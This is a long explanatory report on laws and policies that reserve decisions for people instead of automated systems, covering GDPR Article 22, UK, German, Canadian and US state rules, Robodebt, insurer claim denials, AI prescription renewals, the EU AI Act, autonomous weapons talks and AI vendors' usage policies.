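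Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after failing to agree on a version two weeks earlier. The May wording on Article 22 may have changed. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects the Parliament's position in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text and it takes effect.

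### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, a test the ICO explains in draft guidance. Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions, and Article 22C the safeguards. Article 22D lets the government add to the safeguards or specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect.

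Under the old article, a UK employer could let software reject job applicants only if one of the three exceptions applied. It now needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, but must also provide the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

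The ICO lists two restrictions on this freedom. One is that an organisation may not automate a significant decision based even partly on special category data unless the decision rests entirely on the person's explicit consent, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The employer's software may not use health data to reject applicants automatically, for example, unless one of these conditions is met.

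The other restriction is that an organisation can't use "recognised legitimate interests" as its legal basis for fully automated significant decisions. These interests are purposes that Parliament has approved in advance as being in the public interest. An organisation using this basis for other processing does not have to weigh its purpose against the person's rights.

Whether a decision is significant can depend on who it affects. The ICO's examples include an online game that profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. If an organisation can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

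The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), as amended, sets similar but looser rules for police and other law enforcement bodies. These rules cover only automated decisions that adversely affect someone. A police force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person with real influence over the decision reconsiders it as soon as reasonably practicable. That review may not happen until after the decision has taken effect.

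The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The ICO had consulted on the draft until 29 May and expected to publish a final version that summer, so organisations should check for it before relying on the March draft. Since 12 May, regulations have also required the ICO to prepare a code of practice, which is not expected to take effect until 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. The duties already apply, and they fall on the organisation that uses the software, even if it bought the software from someone else. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

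### Germany and Canada: limits on public authorities

Germany also limits automation by public authorities according to how much judgement a decision requires. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate an administrative act (a binding ruling on an individual case) only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for its own assessment. A decision to grant a fixed payment that follows from an applicant's age and income could qualify. If the law says an authority "may" order the demolition of an illegal building, the order would not qualify, because an official has to decide whether demolition is justified.

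This rule reserves judgement for officials, but a decision that involves no discretion can still be wrong if the facts are incomplete. Section 24 of the same act therefore requires an authority that automates its rulings to consider relevant information the person provides that the automatic procedure would miss. German tax law applies this duty by letting taxpayers enter unusual circumstances in a special field of the tax return, after which an official has to look at the case. The field is cheap to build and brings in an official before the decision, but it helps only people who know that their circumstances are unusual.

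The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make decisions and systems that support officials' decisions. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system on one of four levels based on its likely effect.

| Level | Likely impact | May the system decide alone? |
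|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

Higher levels also bring stricter duties, for example on outside review and on explaining decisions. The scheme resembles the advice to consider severity and reversibility first, but it also scores them. Systems that score above 50% of the possible impact points reach level III, but a department with enough protective measures can subtract 15% from its score. A system at 55% would then fall to level II and no longer need a person to make its decisions. The protective measures may well reduce the risk, but the scoring also gives a department that wants to avoid human review a reason to answer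 the questionnaire in its own favor.

### California and Colorado

California regulates technology that uses personal information to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that provision after businesses objected. The final rules exempt most tools that advise a person who makes the actual decision.

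California's rules apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law and to significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people before using automated decision-making technology, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a person with power to overturn the decision. For some hiring, admission and work-allocation decisions, it does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, as long as the technology works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. A Californian job applicant may therefore be less likely than a British one to get a person to review the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

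Colorado's 2024 act on artificial intelligence was wider, covering AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision even if a person made that decision. Businesses would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, explain adverse decisions, let people correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 to consider changes. Both the duties and the effective date may have changed since then, so the current statute is worth checking.

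### Robodebt

The worst fault of Australia's Robodebt scheme was in the facts it used to make decisions. Most Australians on unemployment and student benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held income figures from employers, usually for a whole year. When the figures did not match, a government officer used to investigate, sometimes by asking an employer for pay records. From 2015 the government replaced much of this work with an automated process, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

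The system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the employer's figure. If they did not reply or could not supply old payslips, it divided the employer's figure evenly across the period, often 26 fortnights, and recalculated the benefit from those averages. Some letters went to old addresses, and some concerned income from more than five years earlier.

In an invented example of the error, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She reports her income correctly throughout. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. It calculates that she should have received A$50 a fortnight instead of A$500, and bills her A$5,850 for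 the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against debts calculated this way, but the government did not appeal and kept raising such debts. It recovered money from people's benefits and tax refunds, and used private debt collectors. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone. A few days later, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that an average could not establish that she owed a debt.

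By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed in 2020 to repay the money. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt demands. Its 2023 report found the scheme unfair and unlawful, and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government, with a clear way to seek review and a body to audit the systems. The commission also referred several people for possible further action. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, but in February 2025 it opened an investigation into six of them.

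Having a person approve each debt at the end would probably not have prevented this. The arithmetic was correct, but the file did not show what the recipient had earned each fortnight, and the reviewer would have needed the time and authority to find out. Robodebt also complicates the German rule, because calculating an overpayment involves little discretion. The useful protections would have been the need for legal authority and the duty to consider facts the system lacks. Automation was not the only cause. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015, which was also unlawful. Removing officers from fact-finding let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times and left benefit recipients to correct it.

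### Permission or prohibition

Supporters of a prohibition want the organisation to have to act first. Under a prohibition, it needs an exception before it automates a decision, whereas a permissive law lets it begin and leaves the person affected to notice the decision, understand it and object. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) opposes the Commission's rewrite because it would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". Robodebt supports this view. The government invited people to correct the figures, and they could appeal, but such safeguards do little for someone who never got the letter or no longer has the payslips.

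ICO research points to a similar weakness. According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions without properly telling candidates, and several did not realise or accept that they were doing so. The ICO published this research less than two months after the UK's rules changed, so many of these employers were probably breaking the old prohibition too, and a stricter law does little to change what organisations do if they don't think it applies to them.

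The permissive side can also argue that unclear exceptions do harm. If "necessary" means that no person could do the job, the contract exception is almost useless, because a person could read nearly any application given enough time. If it means only that automation is convenient, little of the prohibition remains. An organisation unsure which reading applies may add a reviewer who approves everything, or a consent box that everyone ticks, and neither protects anyone. Clear permission may make it more willing to admit that its decisions are automated and to pay for a proper appeal. Huq's evidence that human reviewers sometimes make results worse also counts against requiring human review everywhere.

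If the exceptions are unclear, that is a good reason to clarify them but a weaker reason to abandon the prohibition. The EU's data protection authorities want to clarify the exceptions and keep the prohibition, and the Council's May draft attempts this. Permission with safeguards suits decisions that people learn about at once and can easily reverse, such as a refused store card. Prohibition is more suitable when people are unlikely to find out about a decision or can't wait for an appeal, such as those living on benefits. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, as Canada does by impact level and the UK does for special category data.

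Articles 22 and 22A to 22D apply only to solely automated decisions. An employer that adds a genuine reviewer therefore falls outside both laws, and one that adds a token reviewer may wrongly believe that it does too. If organisations can easily avoid both laws, the choice between them matters less than it seems. Much depends on what regulators and courts accept as real human involvement.

| Law | Who must follow it | Starting point | When a person must be involved | Position in December 2026 |
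|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Public bodies and businesses | Prohibition with three exceptions | Before a significant decision, unless an exception applies; on request under the contract and consent exceptions | In force; lawmakers are considering a rewrite |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Public bodies and businesses | Permission with safeguards | On request; beforehand for special category data unless a condition applies | In force; statutory code not expected before 2027 |
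| Germany, section 35a | Public authorities | Prohibition unless a law allows automation | Whenever the authority has discretion or room for assessment | In force |
| Canada, federal directive | Federal departments | Depends on impact level | For the final decision at levels III and IV | In force |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses under the state privacy law | Permission with notice and usually an opt-out | After an opt-out, or on appeal if the business offers one instead | In force; existing users must comply from 1 January 2027 |
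| Colorado, 2024 act | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Permission with duties against discrimination | On appeal, where technically feasible | Check the current statute; the legislature postponed the act to consider changes |

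## Bans in health care, justice and the use of force

Under general data-protection law, each organisation chooses who reviews a decision, but sector rules often specify who must do it, such as a licensed physician or a military commander. Some also list what that person must consider first. The rules differ widely in strictness. In Texas, an insurer's software may not make even part of a decision to refuse treatment, while Utah is testing software meant to renew prescriptions on its own.

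### The disputes over refused medical cover

US health insurers usually pay only for treatment they consider medically necessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each diagnosis with a list of procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the refusals for mismatches in batches.

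Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool without AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because it checked bills after treatment. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case continue. The ruling means only that those claims could succeed if the patients prove the facts.

Another dispute concerns nH Predict, software from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long an older patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care against doctors' advice and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. UnitedHealth says the tool is used to guide carers, not to decide coverage. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract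 to proceed.

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is not the software's error rate, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the families' own complaint, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The health news site STAT reported a more telling allegation, that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate. If that is true, the estimate largely determined the outcome even though employees handled every case.

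In 2022, UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9% in 2020, according to a US Senate subcommittee that examined the company's data. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the figures do not show that software caused the rise.

### SB 1120 and similar state laws

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, adds that an insurer's "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This wording would cover a simple sorting program as well as a language model, so an insurer could not avoid the ban by arguing that its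 tool is not AI.

The law also requires the reviewing clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which rules out signing a batch of refusals unread. A refusal sent to the treating provider must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Insurers have five business days to decide most requests for future treatment, and 72 hours if waiting would endanger the patient. A wilful breach by a health plan is a crime. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and does not require insurers to measure how often clinicians disagree with the software.

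The ban on delay stops software from holding up a request indefinitely without refusing it, which a ban on refusals alone would allow. It is less clear whether software may approve requests. The ban does not mention approvals, but the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. That sentence refers back to the older rule on refusals, so an insurer can probably still let software approve a request.

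Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, argued that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history", according to the Mountain View Voice. That reason may weaken as software improves, but patients would still have an interest in having a named professional answer for the refusal.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that SB 1120 matches federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private plans at issue in the nH Predict case. At least four more states passed similar laws in 2025, though their wording differs in important ways.

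| State | Law | Limit on refusals for medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 (2024) | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Maryland | HB 820 (2025) | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Texas | SB 815 (2025) | Software may not make the decision, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska | LB 77 (2025) | Software may not be the sole basis for the decision |
| Arizona | HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent judgement |

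Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can rely heavily on software if it also has some other basis for refusing. Arizona's wording addresses the problem alleged at Cigna more directly, since a doctor who signs without reading does not exercise independent judgement. None of these laws covers everyone with private insurance, because many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law largely exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

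California's attorney general has applied the same principle beyond insurance, in a bulletin that bars AI from replacing a physician's decision-making (McCarty, 2025, *California AG advisory tightens down on AI in health care*). McCarty notes that this seems to make some products illegal in California even though the federal regulator has cleared them.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments and issue initial decisions. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and ends on 31 December 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs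 Medicare. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must sign off every refusal.

The agency thus requires a person to make any refusal, as California does, but it has left outsiders with little means of checking the review. CMS and one of the companies, Humata, declined to disclose how Humata's algorithm works or what financial incentives it had negotiated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so a clinician who works for one may have a reason, apart from automation bias, to agree with a recommendation to refuse. The digital rights group EFF has sued for the programme's records.

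Early evidence concerns delay more than wrongful refusal. According to a report from the Office of Senator Cantwell, approvals in the University of Washington's medical system had taken one day for urgent requests and three days for routine ones. Under WISeR they took 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal pain injections. These figures come from one hospital system in April 2026, a few months after the launch, and it is unclear whether the software, the clinicians or the paperwork caused the wait. Still, they show that patients can go without care for weeks under a rule that requires a person to sign refusals but does not address delay.

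WISeR may not run its full term. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes a possible repeal after a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois has restricted the use of AI in care as well as in payment for it. In August 2025, after reports of chatbots giving vulnerable people dangerous advice, the state passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy in the state. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for support such as keeping records. They need the patient's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

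Under the act, a therapist may let software draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, so the approval is a reserved decision. The act also bans therapists from letting software hold therapeutic conversations with patients or detect their emotions, even if the therapist supervises it.

The act is consistent with a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which people wanted less automation in mental health than in any other area, though most still wanted some. The ban disadvantages people who cannot find or afford a therapist, because an unsuitable chatbot may be the only help available late at night. It applies to services offered as therapy, so it probably does not stop someone from discussing their depression with a general-purpose chatbot. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material.

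### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah, by contrast, lets an AI system take part in a routine medical decision, whether to renew a prescription. On 6 January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved US programme of this kind (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). The state agreed to temporarily relax certain rules for the company Doctronic, on several conditions.

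- The system may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). High-risk drugs are excluded.
- A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the permitted renewal periods as 30, 60 or 90 days.
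- The system must verify the patient's identity, check for reasons not to give the drug and pass uncertain cases to a clinician, as Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) explains.
- Physicians must review the system's output for the first 250 patients.

These limits follow the criteria of severity and reversibility fairly closely. A clinician has already judged that the patient needs the drug, the renewal is short, and running out of blood-pressure tablets can itself do harm. Like Norway's immigration directorate, the system can approve alone but must hand doubtful cases to a person. A patient's condition may have changed since the original prescription, so wrongful approvals deserve more attention here than in an insurance office.

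In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven proposed renewals out of every 100 requests. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, but the system acting alone would have renewed all of those prescriptions.

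The results provide little evidence of how safe it would be to remove the physicians. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may also have followed the system's recommendations too readily. When Fierce Healthcare reported the results, the pilot had not yet tested the system without physician review. The state has begun an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in April to raise concerns. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the physicians and other clinicians in charge of licensing felt "blindsided". The office then examined whether to require access to the records held by a patient's regular doctor. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information available in the pilot with what other prescribers normally have when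 they renew a drug. The comparison is fair, since a busy physician may not have the full record either, but as Robodebt showed, an automated process can repeat a mistake caused by missing facts far more often than one official could.

### Police and courts under the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or their personality traits. The Act's introductory text lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of such traits. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they have done. Police may still use AI to support an officer's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to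 the crime.

In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" refers to the evidence behind a prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to the lack of human involvement in a decision. A police force therefore can't comply by having an experienced officer review a prediction based only on someone's age, address and debts. But a force that adds one relevant fact may escape the ban, depending on how strictly authorities judge the link between that fact and the crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so software that forecasts which streets burglars will target generally falls outside it.

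Article 14(5) sets a different rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A Detroit case shows why the second check must be separate. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched his driving-licence photo to a blurred image from a shop camera. A security contractor had also picked him from a set of photos, but she had not seen the theft, only the same footage. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial-recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

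Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm about one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer follows the first, both will confirm one in ten. The actual rate will fall somewhere in between even when reviewers work separately, because software tends to pick out people who look alike, and a close resemblance can fool both reviewers.

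EU or national law can remove Article 14(5)'s two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of the technology, so the rule may protect people least where a false match could lead to their detention.

The Act does not ban courts from using AI, but it treats a system as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The system's maker and user must then meet duties such as testing and human oversight. Tools for translation or for removing names from judgments are not high-risk. According to the Act's introductory text, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use this text to interpret the Act, but it does not create a separate prohibition. Some national laws are stricter, such as the French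 ban on basing a court ruling on an automated personality profile.

US courts have given judges more freedom to use automated scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons for the sentence. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a high score influenced those decisions anyway.

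The EU postponed parts of the Act in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June and that it took effect on 27 July. Article 14(5) and the duties for court systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, the latest date in the Commission's original proposal. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) remains in force. Until December 2027, any duty to have two people check a biometric match must come from other laws.

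### Human judgement and human control over weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use.

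Many other governments want to require human control. Control is a person's power to direct, limit and stop the weapon, whereas judgement concerns how a person decides to use force, including whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. For example, a commander might study the intelligence, decide that an attack on a column of tanks is lawful, and send a drone to search for the tanks for six hours. The commander has exercised judgement, but nobody has control if nobody can recall the drone when refugees enter the area. Conversely, an operator who can stop any strike but only glances at each target before approving it has control but exercises little judgement.

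The United States objects to a fixed standard of control because weapons and battles differ. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) contrasts a defence against incoming drones, which may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, with a weapon that circles over a city before attacking, which may need more human input. In a UN submission, the United States argued that the law should focus on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, not on how sophisticated it is. It also contends that existing law requires judgement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, US delegates added that countries understand "human control" in different ways.

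Reports from Gaza cast doubt on whether requiring human judgement is a sufficient safeguard. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told journalists about Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before approving it, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's military disputed this, saying that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person formally had the chance to judge every case but exercised little judgement. Because people approved the strikes, Lavender was advisory and would fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

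One practical advantage of a control requirement is that an investigator can check whether a weapon had a working off switch or a limit on where it could operate. It is much harder to establish how carefully a commander thought.

### The 2026 weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

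To achieve this, the draft said countries should limit the types of target a weapon can attack alone, how many attacks it can carry out, and over what area and for how long it can operate. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, and either people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself. The draft also said a person should assess the legal obligations. None of these measures requires an operator to steer the weapon constantly, so the US objection to rigid control applies less to this draft than to a stricter treaty that some campaigners might prefer.

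More than 70 countries supported a binding standard of this kind in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By July the group had a new draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to adopt it, but strongly recommended adding the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

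The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, but wanted two more limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, since a machine might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also proposes that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus used to carry soldiers may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

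The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair and Türkiye both described the final wording as "control and human judgment". That word order avoids the phrase "human control" and seems to leave open who or what must exercise the control.

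Countries also disagree about what the agreed text requires. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each country to choose its form, and sees no need for new restrictions. The United States has resisted the phrase "human control". Austria wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty, while China and the UK supported further work by consensus.

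The dispute over wording is therefore separate from the dispute over binding rules. A country can endorse human control and still oppose a treaty that would let others judge whether it keeps enough control. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, so nobody may be accountable when a weapon makes an error, as In den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

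The review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. For now, limits on autonomous weapons come from existing law and each country's own policy.

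### Nuclear weapons

The United States has accepted the term "human control" for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The commitment is political, with no inspections or penalties. It was probably easier to make than one on conventional weapons because it concerns a single, grave decision that neither leader wanted to give up.

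The statement covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false and reported it as a malfunction. A leader with a few minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust such a system, so software can in effect determine the launch decision even if a person formally makes it. The United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep people involved in all actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision as well as executing it.

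### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to reserve decisions for people through its contract. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) describes how a $200 million contract collapsed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that might no longer apply if models improve.

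The department argued that lawful military decisions belong to the government and that a private company should not restrict them. The department's directive already required human judgement, but it permits some fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit was stricter.

The government then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors not to do business with it. Judge Rita Lin ruled against these measures on 27 August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". A narrower case was then still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

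The ruling protects a supplier that refuses a use, but it does not require the customer to accept the limit. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the department may choose another provider. The department reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Because the department can rewrite its directive without asking a supplier, how much the agreement restricts it depends partly on whether the agreement fixes the policy as it stood at signing.

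## Writing a rule that prohibits automation

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how much can depend on the wording of a limit. Many organisations promise to keep "a human in the loop", but staff can't tell from that phrase which person has to act, when, or with what power. A usable rule specifies all three in advance, so that they aren't left to someone who wants to automate the process.

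### The parts of a rule

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which outcome, and for whom? | Staff disagree about whether the rule applies |
| Direction | Refusals, approvals or both? | The rule slows harmless approvals or misses dangerous ones |
| Step | Which steps must software not take? | Software leaves the decision to a person but settles the result |
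| Decision-maker | Which role, with what training and authority? | Someone who cannot change the result signs it |
| Timing | Before what event must the person decide? | The review starts after the letter has gone out |
| Information | What must the person look at? | The person sees only a score |
| Exceptions | When may software decide alone, and who can allow it? | Managers invent exceptions as they go |
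| Record | What must the person write down? | Nobody can check whether the review happened |
| Breach | What happens to the decision and to the software? | A wrongful refusal stands |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds businesses that build on the company's Claude models, contains most of these parts. In eleven areas, including credit, insurance, housing and employment, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation, with authority to change it, before a business acts on it or gives it to someone as advice. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. Anthropic can warn customers who break the policy, restrict their use or cut them off.

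Under the policy, a business does not need a reviewer before it pays an insurance claim, approves care that a clinician has ordered, or grants a health service or public benefit, as long as the decision is wholly in the person's favour. A reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify, so an insurer can't avoid a review by making a token offer. Loan approvals are not exempt, so a lender needs a reviewer whether it approves or refuses a loan. That seems sensible, because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

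The policy also restricts different steps in different areas. In the eleven areas, Claude may recommend an outcome, but in criminal justice nobody may use it even to "suggest" whom to arrest, charge or release, so a police force could not comply by adding a reviewer. The policy does not specify what the reviewer must read or require a record of the review, and a company that used it as a model would need to add both requirements.

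A few words can change a rule's scope considerably. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* of August 2025, the review requirement then applied only to outputs shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. An employer could have argued that the requirement did not cover its internal ranking of job applicants. The current policy explicitly covers ranking candidates. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred customers from automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The version in force since 20 November, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), has wider wording, which refers to "high-stakes actions" and includes transactions and submissions. The change matters for AI agents, which can file a form or move money without anyone having identified a decision. But OpenAI does not define human review, so a customer might claim that a glance is enough.

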